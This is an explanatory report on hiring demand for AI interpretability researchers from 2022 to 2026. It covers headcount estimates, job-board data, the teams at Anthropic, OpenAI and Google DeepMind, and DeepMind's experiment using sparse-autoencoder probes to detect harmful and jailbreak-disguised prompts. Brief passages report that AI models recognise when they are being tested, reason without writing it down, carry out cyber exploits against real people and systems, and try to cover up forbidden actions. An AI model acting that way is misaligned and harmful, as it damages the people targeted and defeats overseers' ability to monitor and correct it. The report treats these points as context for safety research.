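# Hiring demand for AI interpretability researchers, 2022 to 2026

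## What interpretability researchers do, and how demand for them is measured

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and almost every other modern AI system. Engineers train a neural network with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network does its task well. Nobody decides what any one of those numbers is for, so even the engineers cannot tell how the network works just by looking at them. Interpretability researchers try to find out, partly from scientific curiosity and partly for safety, since a developer who could inspect a model's workings would not have to judge it by its answers alone.

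Most of the jobs this report covers are in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. The AI company Anthropic calls this reverse-engineering in its job advertisements. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Chris Olah, who now leads interpretability research there, with one of the first systematic attempts to open up a network and understand all its pieces. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, compares the move to studying networks' internals with psychology's shift from behaviourism, which looked only at what subjects did, to cognitive neuroscience.

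In 2022, only a few organisations paid anyone to do interpretability research. By 2026, the field had large laboratory teams, fellowships and venture-backed startups. Despite this growth, it is hard to judge how long the demand will last, partly because many of the figures people quote for demand measure something else.

### The work itself

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which the model's layers update one after another. Interpretability researchers call these numbers activations, or the model's internal activity. Most of their work is recording activations, or changing them and seeing how the output changes.

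Some researchers look for circuits, groups of components that carry out one small task. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 a team at Redwood Research, a Californian nonprofit, worked out how the smallest version of the model does this. Some components detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name. The team tested this explanation by overwriting the output of individual components and checking whether the model still gave the right name.

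Circuits are hard to find because each number in a model's activity is usually involved in many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to copy the activity using only a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, such as a date or a line of legal boilerplate. Training penalises both errors in the copy and total feature activity, and the researcher sets the balance. A stronger penalty on activity leaves fewer active features, which are easier to read but leave out more of the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports results for a one-layer model and a set of 131,072 features. With a mild penalty on activity, about 100 features were active at a time and the copy kept 98% of the original's value for predicting text. A penalty five times as strong cut the active features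 to 20 and the share to 91%.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect one property, such as harmful intent. To build one for hacking requests, a researcher collects examples of malicious and innocent requests, records the model's activations for each, and trains the classifier to separate the two groups. The probe can then run alongside the deployed model with little extra computation. Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring* gives probes against misuse for cyberattacks as an example of what a new recruit would help build.

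Steering means changing a model's internal activity. A researcher might average the activations for cheerful replies, subtract the average for gloomy ones, and add the difference to the model's activations as it writes. If the method works, the replies turn cheerful. Similar interventions can test an explanation of how a model works. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic switched SAE features off, or doubled them, and measured how much worse a small model became at predicting text. The effect was larger than expected by chance, which is some evidence that the features matter to the model's computation and aren't just patterns that appeal to people. Anthropic called the result preliminary.

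These tasks suit different people. Tracing a circuit takes patience with small experiments and sometimes a lot of mathematics. By April 2024 Anthropic was training autoencoders with several million features, which requires engineers who can run large computations. Fitting a probe is ordinary machine learning, and the difficulty is mostly in finding realistic examples of the behaviour. Demand for interpretability researchers can therefore rise for one kind of applicant while falling for another.

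### How many there were in 2022

Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimates the number of full-time researchers at each organisation working on AI safety, using staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and information from people who worked there. The total for technical researchers was 277, which McAleese rounded to 300, with a range from 99 to 558.

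The count doesn't list interpretability researchers separately, but it shows how few technical safety researchers the likely employers had: 15 at Anthropic (range 5 to 40, low confidence), 12 at Redwood Research, 10 at the London startup Conjecture, and 20 each at DeepMind and OpenAI. Only some of them worked on interpretability.

Anthropic's interpretability team estimated in April 2024 that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. The team held 17 of them and had hired ten people in 2023. If all ten were still there, at most seven members had joined by the end of 2022. If the rest of the field grew at the same pace, the whole field had about twenty full-time positions at that point. This is a rough extrapolation, and the true figure could easily be double.

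In August 2022, Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic and was working independently, advertised for an assistant to work remotely for two or three months at $50 an hour, paid from a grant. The field had few other job openings that year. Nanda later came to lead Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

### McAleese's count of 2025

Three years later, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with two half-time workers counting as one FTE. The estimate comes from a list of 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 FTEs in total.

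Ten of the organisations are labelled "interpretability", and together they have 122 staff, about a fifth of the active total. Anthropic accounts for 40 and Goodfire, a startup, for 29. The nonprofit Transluce has 15, David Bau's university group has 12, and Timaeus, which studies how structure forms during training, has 8. The other five have between two and five people each.

The figure of 122 is less reliable than it looks because McAleese gave each organisation a single category. All 40 safety researchers he attributed to Anthropic count as interpretability staff, although the company also has safety teams that do other work. None of Google DeepMind's 30 or OpenAI's 15 count, because he put those companies in other categories, although both have interpretability teams. These errors may partly cancel out, but the table doesn't show by how much.

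The individual entries are also uncertain. McAleese said he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and that the final number for each organisation was "an intuitive guess". For the big laboratories, he relied partly on their research agendas and outputs. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The count mostly leaves out researchers who do safety-relevant work at a university or company without any safety label.

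The total doubled from about 300 to 600 in three years, but the two figures do not cover the same people. The 2022 figure included 80 "others", among them independent researchers, doctoral students and trainees, whereas the later table consists almost entirely of organisations. Without those 80, the total tripled, from 197 to 604. However, some of the apparent growth comes from McAleese finding people who were already working in 2022. For example, the later list includes the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which was founded in 2018 and credited with 20 FTEs but is missing from the 2022 table. A commenter who noticed that McAleese's revisions always went upward suggested that the 2025 total might be too low by 50 to 100%.

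McAleese also fitted a curve to the data and got growth of 21% a year. That figure deserves less weight than the two totals, because McAleese assumed that each organisation had its present staff from the day it opened, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. The assumption overstates headcounts in the early years and understates growth, as McAleese acknowledged when a reader objected to the figure for 2015.

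A slightly later set of estimates approaches the field from another side. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the work by research agenda and guesses at the FTEs behind each:

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering, including circuits | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts, including probes | 50–100 |
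| Activation engineering (steering) | 20–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |

The rows overlap because one person can belong to several agendas, so adding them up would count many people twice. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, but its guess for reverse engineering alone could exceed McAleese's figure for all interpretability, probably because a review based on papers includes academics whom a list of safety organisations omits. A total in the low hundreds by the end of 2025 fits both sources. That is several times the number in 2022, though neither source supports a precise growth rate.

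### Which figures show demand

Hiring demand here means the paid jobs that employers fill or try to fill. The number of people who want those jobs is supply, which in a fashionable field can change independently of demand.

CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, used separate data to measure demand and workforce size in the wider AI labour market. To estimate demand, its researchers ran a classifier over American job postings from 2010 to February 2026 and found about 1.6 million for people who build AI systems. They used employee profiles to estimate the size of the workforce. Interpretability is too small a field for these methods, so anyone studying it has to piece together information that employers and programmes publish.

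Headcounts such as McAleese's measure demand that employers have already met. They change slowly, since a team that stops recruiting can stay the same size for a while. Job advertisements change sooner and show which roles employers want to fill next. Fellowship places are also a kind of demand, since a funder pays for them, but they are for trainees and need not lead to permanent jobs. Applications to those fellowships measure supply, or how many people want to enter the field. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, receives far more applications than it has places, but that does not show how many researchers employers want to hire.

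Conference submissions also measure supply, and they are easy to misread. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual meetings, hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in Seoul. The workshop received about 800 submissions and accepted fewer than 200. The previous edition, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, attracted over 600 attendees, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 event, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

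A great many people clearly now do this kind of research, but the 800 papers are not a count of job-seekers, because a paper usually has several authors and one author can submit several papers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), also invited work that the main conference had already accepted or that was under review elsewhere, so submitting took little extra work. The acceptance rate, under one in four, reflects the organisers' standards and the space in the programme, not employers' budgets.

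### What the job advertisements show

The best public record of job advertisements comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a job board for work on large global risks. The board carried an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, according to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). The number rose during 2023, levelled off through 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. By September 2025, 80,000 Hours was directing readers to more than 300 AI safety roles (*Survey results*, 2025).

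Weronika Zurek later obtained the underlying data for *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), which covers March 2023 to March 2026. If the two analyses define the field in roughly the same way, subtracting the earlier monthly averages from Zurek's total leaves around 120 postings a month from January 2025 onward. On that estimate, demand was still growing, but much more slowly than between 2023 and 2024. Staff at 80,000 Hours add that they got better at finding jobs over the years, so some of the earlier jump may reflect more thorough searching.

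These figures don't count interpretability jobs separately, because the board tags postings by broad skill and has no tag for interpretability. Research is the most common tag, appearing on 43% of all postings. Of the 645 postings at large AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 49% were tagged information security, 39% software engineering and 37% research, which amounts to 239 research postings in three years. An unknown share of those were for interpretability jobs, and a few of the engineering postings may have been too. The figures also show that a boom in AI safety hiring need not be mostly a boom in research jobs.

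The number of advertisements also does not exactly match the number of vacancies. Zurek notes that one posting can cover several hires, that employers sometimes post the same job twice, and that they fill many positions without advertising. Some listings only invite expressions of interest. A program that counted web pages would have recorded a job for a research manager in interpretability at Anthropic, which kept the advertisement up with a note that no such position was open, while inviting researchers and engineers to apply for other roles on the team.

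### Three kinds of volatility

A field can be an unreliable place to work even as its number of jobs grows, because the work those jobs involve and the employers who offer them can change.

The figures since 2022 are fairly reassuring. Headcounts rose, and the job board shows nothing worse than a flat stretch in 2024. However, both series mostly describe AI safety as a whole, so interpretability hiring could have fallen without either showing it.

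The work itself has been less steady. Researchers now distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at a near-complete account of how a model computes, from pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever internal or simpler method helps with a concrete safety problem and judges the result on measurable tasks. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 workshop partly around the dispute between the two approaches. Job descriptions already reflect this dispute. Google DeepMind, which has cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, advertised applied posts in which it expected recruits to split their time equally between new research and using existing methods.

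Some of this was foreseeable. Tom Henighan of Anthropic warned in 2024 that the field's first theories would probably turn out wrong, and compared them to caloric, the imaginary fluid that early physicists used to explain heat. He meant this hopefully, since caloric theory led to lasting results about engines, but it is less comforting for an employee who has specialised in a single method. No public dataset tracks this kind of change, so the evidence has to come from job advertisements and teams' published plans.

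Six of the ten interpretability organisations in McAleese's table date from 2024, and they hold 57 of the 122 FTEs, so nearly half the posts he counted were at employers less than two years old. Jobs at older institutions are not necessarily more secure. According to the same table, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, ended its technical research in 2024, and McAleese also lists it among the non-technical organisations as an advocacy group with five staff. Hiring at large companies changes too. 80,000 Hours found fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind over the year to March 2025. A researcher who loses a post because of such changes can often do the same work elsewhere if the new employer wants the same methods.

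## Anthropic and OpenAI: interpretability teams inside two laboratories

Interpretability research at both Anthropic and OpenAI began with Chris Olah, who studied image-recognition networks at Google and then led the interpretability team at OpenAI. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei and others from OpenAI, and he still leads its interpretability research. OpenAI had to rebuild its team without him and has since reorganised the surrounding safety departments more than once.

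### How large Anthropic's team is

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the company's direction and moved it from images to language models. They soon found simple mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns. Sparse autoencoders later made the work much bigger, and research on that scale needs engineers as well as scientists. Anthropic extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

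In the summer of 2023 Anthropic told applicants for *Research Scientist, Interpretability* that it would take on a few people over two or three months and then probably slow hiring "while the team settles". By April 2024 the interpretability team had 17 members, and Anthropic had divided most of them into groups for dictionary learning (training sparse autoencoders), attention and circuits. A smaller working group, shared with the team that trains new models, looked for model designs that would be easier to interpret. Anthropic expected to keep growing the team "substantially" that year and into 2025.

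Anthropic has published no later headcount that would show whether it did, but author lists give a rough substitute. At least 13 people signed parts of the April 2024 update, so an author list can come fairly close to the team's true size. Anthropic's main circuits paper of March 2025 had more than twenty authors, which suggests growth, although some may have belonged to other teams. McAleese's figure of 40 for 2025 is less useful because it was a guess at the number of safety researchers across Anthropic. Some time after the circuits paper, Anthropic's job listing for *Research Manager, Interpretability* described the team as fast-growing and interpretability as one of the company's "core research bets" on safety.

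The job board Welcome to the Jungle put the company's staff growth at 190% over twelve months in 2026, nearly tripling the number of employees. If the interpretability team had started that year with 40 people, it would have needed about 116 by the end to keep pace. Nothing public suggests that it got that large. It seems more likely that the team grew but became a smaller part of the company, though that is a guess. A smaller share would matter less to applicants, who care mostly about the number of posts, than to anyone judging how much the company's leaders value the work.

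### Why Anthropic pays for it

Amodei argues for interpretability mainly on safety grounds. Developers cannot predict which harmful behaviours a model might have, and they struggle to rule them out. Deception is especially hard to detect from behaviour alone, because a deceptive model would fake the behaviour that developers observe. Amodei expected AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and he thought it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such systems work.

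He therefore announced that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, with the goal that by 2027 it could "reliably detect most model problems". In the same essay he forecast more cautiously, saying he would bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, much like a brain scan. The 2027 target gave Anthropic a reason to hire quickly, and the longer forecast suggests that it would still want interpretability researchers after 2027, whether or not it met the target.

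He had little evidence for either date. In one exercise, a "red team" at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This shows that the tools can help an investigation, but not that they were necessary or that they would find a flaw nobody had planted.

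Amodei also gave a commercial reason. Some businesses cannot use a model whose decisions they cannot explain, and in mortgage lending the law can require an explanation. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in such industries, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. If customers paid for interpretability, the team's budget would depend less on its managers' views about safety. But Anthropic has given no figure for revenue from interpretability, and the team itself now cites safety as the reason for its work.

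### What has come of the 2027 target

Amodei had hoped that interpretability would become a standard part of testing the most capable models before release. Anthropic took a step towards this in September 2025, when it included interpretability tests in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers looked for internal signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and suppressed them. In some cases the model then behaved worse. Ordinary testing would have had trouble finding this, because a model may behave well only because it recognises the test.

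Using interpretability to assess new models connects interpretability jobs to Anthropic's product. Anthropic releases models several times a year and has to assess each one, so the work recurs, unlike a research project that ends. The connection is still fairly loose, because Anthropic assessed its earlier models without interpretability and could do so again if it had to.

By the end of 2026 the team had reorganised its research around such uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically aimed at "fully understanding" neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. He writes that its priorities "shifted substantially" over the past year towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring for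 misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its output and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, including less detailed descriptions of how models work.

One of several reasons Lindsey gives for the shift is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Developers currently learn a lot from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading it takes little effort, but it works only as long as the model writes down the reasoning that matters. In the system card (the testing report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Testers can measure this without interpretability by asking for an immediate answer, but the result strengthens the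 case for methods that inspect activations directly. OpenAI has reported a similar decline, finding GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another reason is that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of effort into investigating these cases. The investigators often need to know what information drove a decision, and the model's output may not include it.

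The incidents also suggest that Anthropic is not close to its 2027 target, though it still has some time left. A method that reliably detected most model problems should have found more of these before the models did any harm, unless Anthropic had the method and failed to use it. But Amodei's target was always to detect problems, which might not require a complete explanation of the model. In that sense the new priorities fit the target better than the old research programme did.

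The change is more mixed for people who want to work there. Demand for the team's help has clearly risen, and it now comes from colleagues who have to release models and explain incidents. A researcher who joined to reverse-engineer networks completely may find less of that work to do. Methods have also changed. In one project that Anthropic features on the team's page, researchers train Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. That requires skill in training language models and much less of the circuit tracing that the team became known for.

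The job advertisements were slower to change. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* (2026) still described the team's task as reverse-engineering trained models, on the grounds that mechanistic understanding was the most robust way to make advanced systems safe. According to Lindsey, the shift was already under way or began soon afterwards. Applicants would have learned more about the team's work from its recent papers than from the advertisement.

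### Whom Anthropic wants to hire

Anthropic advertises two main kinds of interpretability post, one for scientists and one for engineers. For the 2026 version of *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, it asks for a strong research record "in any field" and some work on interpretability. Applicants must know Python and should be comfortable with "messy experimental science" in a subject whose first textbook is "years away". They must also link to their publications or other research, and the application form directs those who have none to the engineering post.

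The engineering post is no easier to get. Anthropic asks applicants for its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* post to have five to ten or more years of experience building software and some experience contributing to AI research. The sample projects include building a system that collects and shuffles petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of activations for researchers to train on, spreading training across many processors, and building a tool that lets researchers inspect a model's internals from an ordinary programming notebook. A recent graduate with a good interpretability paper would have a better chance applying as a scientist.

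There is no public count of how many of the team are engineers and how many are scientists, and Anthropic plays down the distinction. Every member writes code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets the results. At one point Anthropic also advertised the same pay range for both roles, $315,000 to $560,000 a year. A person's title therefore probably reflects how they were hired more than the work they do.

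Neither post lists mathematics or physics as a requirement. The company compares the team's work with biology, neuroscience and the reverse-engineering of software, and says that AI research has as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. Mathematics and physics have still been common backgrounds on the team. In 2023 most of its members had come from other fields, including physics, mathematics, biology and neuroscience. Josh Batson, who leads the circuits work, trained in pure mathematics, according to his host at the Stanford lecture *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Before joining Anthropic, he had also gained years of experience with data by working on genomics and computational microscopy at a biology research institute.

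A mathematician can therefore get one of these jobs, but none of the advertisements describes a post for someone who would only prove theorems. The phrase "in any field" means that a record in topology or statistical physics counts, and Anthropic lists mathematics and physics among suitable backgrounds for its fellowship. Applicants must also show some interpretability work and a willingness to run experiments every day.

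The advertised pay range for scientists, not counting equity, rose from $280,000 to $600,000 in 2023 to $350,000 to $850,000 in 2026, an increase of about 42% at the top. This is some evidence that good candidates are hard to get. It is weaker evidence about interpretability in particular, because AI companies compete for the same people across many kinds of research, and a team that paid much less than other research teams would lose staff to them.

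### OpenAI after Olah

At OpenAI, Olah's group showed that networks trained on images contain circuits that people can understand. A car detector, for example, combines signals from other detectors and responds to wheels underneath the body of a car. Olah, who led the programme, left for Anthropic, which made this research central to its plans.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, its most prominent attempt to expand safety research, under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder. The team's task was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and its plan included interpretability research. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, Leike for Anthropic, and OpenAI broke up the team.

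OpenAI was evidently still paying people to do ambitious interpretability research eighteen months after it dissolved the team where much of that work had been based. In June 2024 it published a study of sparse autoencoders, the largest of which had 16 million features and was trained on the activity of GPT-4. Sutskever and Leike were among the authors. In November 2025 OpenAI's researchers took a different approach, training small language models in which most of the weights were zero so that the remaining circuits would be easier to trace.

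OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president, and placed this in "a long line of safety exits and team disbandments". Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also reported that one executive would take charge of both research and safety teams.

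In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to an updated article, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Neither the dispute nor the merger was specifically about interpretability, but both affect the people who decide whether an interpretability team gets new posts, and researchers choosing between employers will have read about them.

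### The post that OpenAI still advertises

OpenAI has kept recruiting interpretability researchers through at least some of these changes. OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* (March 2026) invites applications for a team that studies the internal representations of neural networks, both to explain how models behave and to build models whose representations are easier to understand. Recruits would develop their own research plan in mechanistic interpretability, publish their results, and build the infrastructure to study large models. They would also be expected to steer their research towards "demonstrable usefulness and/or long-term scalability". This wording allows for both pragmatic and ambitious interpretability, while some employers now offer a narrower choice.

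OpenAI's requirements are close to Anthropic's. OpenAI looks for a PhD or research experience in computer science, machine learning "or a related field", whereas Anthropic accepts any science. OpenAI also wants at least two years of research engineering, so its single post combines work that Anthropic divides between two. It asks for mathematics only indirectly, as a strong background in "quantitative reasoning". A mathematician without a record in machine learning would probably do better to apply to Anthropic first.

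In 2026 OpenAI advertised a salary of $380,000 to $500,000 for an interpretability *Researcher*. An older listing, in its Safety Systems department, had a range of $310,000 to $460,000. The top of Anthropic's range is now far higher, but wide ranges usually cover several levels of seniority, so a new recruit might well earn about the same at either company.

OpenAI's careers page listed 886 jobs at one point in 2026, many of them in sales, customer support and data centres. Fifteen had titles that began with "Researcher" and belonged to the Alignment or Safety Systems departments. One of the fifteen was for interpretability, a post that has moved between departments and is now under Alignment. The listings suggest that interpretability is a small part of OpenAI's safety hiring, although the number of listings may differ from the number of vacancies.

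One of the other fourteen posts, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, was for work on a rival method. The team studies when a model's chain of thought is informative enough for people to oversee the model. OpenAI already monitors chains of thought in its largest runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. An interpretability team at OpenAI therefore has to offer something that its colleagues cannot get more easily by reading the chain of thought.

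### Why Anthropic has been steadier

On the public record, Anthropic has been the steadier employer of interpretability researchers. It has had the same research lead since 2021 and has repeatedly said that it wanted to enlarge the team, and its chief executive publicly committed the company to a target for the work. OpenAI lost the founder of its interpretability programme and later the two leaders of the team that took over much of it. Several explanations are possible, and the evidence supports some better than others.

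If OpenAI has a smaller interpretability team than Anthropic, that is because it chose to spend its money on other things. Both companies can afford a few dozen interpretability researchers. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, according to Welcome to the Jungle, and OpenAI is trying to fill 886 jobs.

Leadership is a better explanation. Olah and Amodei helped to found Anthropic, and a new executive would find it hard to close a programme that was part of the company's purpose from the beginning. At OpenAI, the work's main supporters left on two occasions, and the organisation changed each time. But two companies are a very small sample, and the causes could run the other way, because the people who care most about this research may have gone where the company already wanted it.

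OpenAI's reliance on the chain of thought may have mattered too. While developers can learn most of what they need to know from a model's written reasoning, they have less reason to pay for research on its activations. If this is right, OpenAI should want more interpretability research as the written reasoning gets less informative. There are some signs of that. In the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI had reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra, it was in talks with the startup Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. The timing could be a coincidence, though, and a company that buys in expertise may not hire many researchers itself. Anthropic also reads its models' written reasoning but still invested heavily in interpretability, so reliance on the chain of thought cannot be the whole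 explanation.

Part of the apparent difference may also come from how the two teams are reported. Most of what is known about Anthropic's team comes from Anthropic, which uses its posts to recruit, while reporters have closely followed changes in OpenAI's safety staff. A department can close while most of its members continue the same work under another manager. Something like this seems to have happened to OpenAI's interpretability researchers, who continued to publish after 2024. Neither company publishes how many interpretability researchers left, moved to other work or lost their jobs. The reorganisations made OpenAI's researchers less certain whom they would work for, but without those numbers we can't tell whether they were also more likely to lose their jobs.

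## Google DeepMind: less work on sparse autoencoders, new posts in applied interpretability

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was putting less work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had taken up most of its 2024. It also published the experiment that helped persuade it to make the change. This was well over a year before Anthropic described its own shift. Google DeepMind was already advertising a new interpretability job when some readers concluded that the company was turning away from the field.

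### A year spent on one method

According to Google DeepMind's first progress update, the team's two main goals in early 2024 were to train SAEs on larger models and to do more basic research on how SAEs work. The team hoped that good enough SAEs would make many other things in interpretability far easier.

The biggest product of that year was Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for two models in Gemma 2, Google's family of small, downloadable models. According to Google DeepMind's 31 July announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), the team trained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. This took about 15% as much computing power as training the larger of the two models. The team also saved some 20 pebibytes of activations, about as much data as a million copies of the English Wikipedia. Outside researchers could now study SAEs without paying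 for this computing and storage.

Google DeepMind credited eight people and two advisers for Gemma Scope. If the eight were most of the team, it had committed heavily to a method whose value was hard to measure. Researchers usually judged a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how accurately it reproduced a model's activity with a given number of active features. Nanda told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that such scores meant little by themselves. An SAE might preserve 90% of a model's performance, but nobody knew whether catching a deceptive model would take 90%, 99%, or something only loosely related to the score. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

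### Testing SAEs on harmful requests

The team then tried SAEs on a practical task, reasoning that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard safety problems, they should already make something new possible. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, a piece of text that tricks a model into complying. These prompts counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked, because the team wanted to detect the user's intent rather than the model's refusal.

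For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. It used four jailbreaks to disguise harmful requests. It also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 similar ones for checking the results.

Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used two jailbreaks and two harmless disguises that were absent from the probes' training data. One disguise was a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters. This test mattered most because attackers keep inventing jailbreaks, and a detector that recognises only the old ones is of little use.

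The team compared two kinds of probe on the nine-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. An ordinary linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the activation values at one layer. An SAE probe uses the SAE's features instead, and the team limited it to a single feature or at most 50. The team did not expect SAE probes to do better on familiar data, but thought they might on unfamiliar data, because an ordinary probe has so many weights that it can fit accidental patterns in the training examples. A probe with only a few meaningful features should have to use the ones that indicate harm.

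The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, an SAE probe did nearly as well as the ordinary one on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

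One possible explanation was that the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on general text, not real conversations. The team trained them further on chats, but this closed only about half the gap.

The team also fitted an ordinary probe to the SAE's copy of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the probe's score by about 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 with the SAEs that had also been trained on chats. Part of the trouble was evidently that the copy had lost information a probe needs to recognise harm in a new setting.

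### How much one failed test proves

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and an ordinary probe may succeed by mixing many related concepts. In that case, even a perfect SAE might not isolate what a safety team wants to detect. Or the model may have the concept, and better SAEs would find what these ones missed. The team guessed that several problems were at work, and said it no longer knew whether even the best possible SAE should beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data.

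The SAEs had also helped improve the ordinary probes they were compared with. While preparing the data, the team noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed giveaways like this before the final comparison. Otherwise the ordinary probes would presumably have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar data. SAEs may not be necessary for this kind of checking, though. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found similar faults by looking at the texts to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly.

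The DeepMind team said its own result would not have been enough to change its plans, and that studies like the one by Kantamneni and colleagues also influenced it. That study compared probes on a wide variety of datasets, and the SAE versions rarely won. The same researchers recalled in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong method for comparison. The study was not fully independent of the DeepMind team, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote it. But Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that ordinary probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception, and other groups had poor results when they used SAEs to steer models or make them forget things. Anthropic's researchers, however, found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse.

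Later research supports the team's doubts about how it had measured progress. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although they accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data. At least on artificial data, then, an SAE can reproduce its input fairly well and still miss most of the features.

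SAEs have done better when researchers do not know what they are looking for. One of Nanda's favourite examples is Anthropic's contest to find a planted flaw, in which a team member in New York who had SAEs found the flaw before colleagues on the West Coast had started work. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. If that is right, detecting harmful intent was an unfavourable test for SAEs, because the DeepMind team already knew what it wanted to detect.

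### What the team cut and what it kept

The team gave lower priority to basic research on SAEs, such as designs that reconstruct activations slightly more accurately with the same number of features. It kept SAEs as a tool, mainly for exploring mysterious behaviour. It planned to use the time saved to compare related models, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before they answer. Smith and colleagues suspected that the whole field had over-invested in SAEs, but they still wanted somebody to study the method's limits and said they might return to it themselves.

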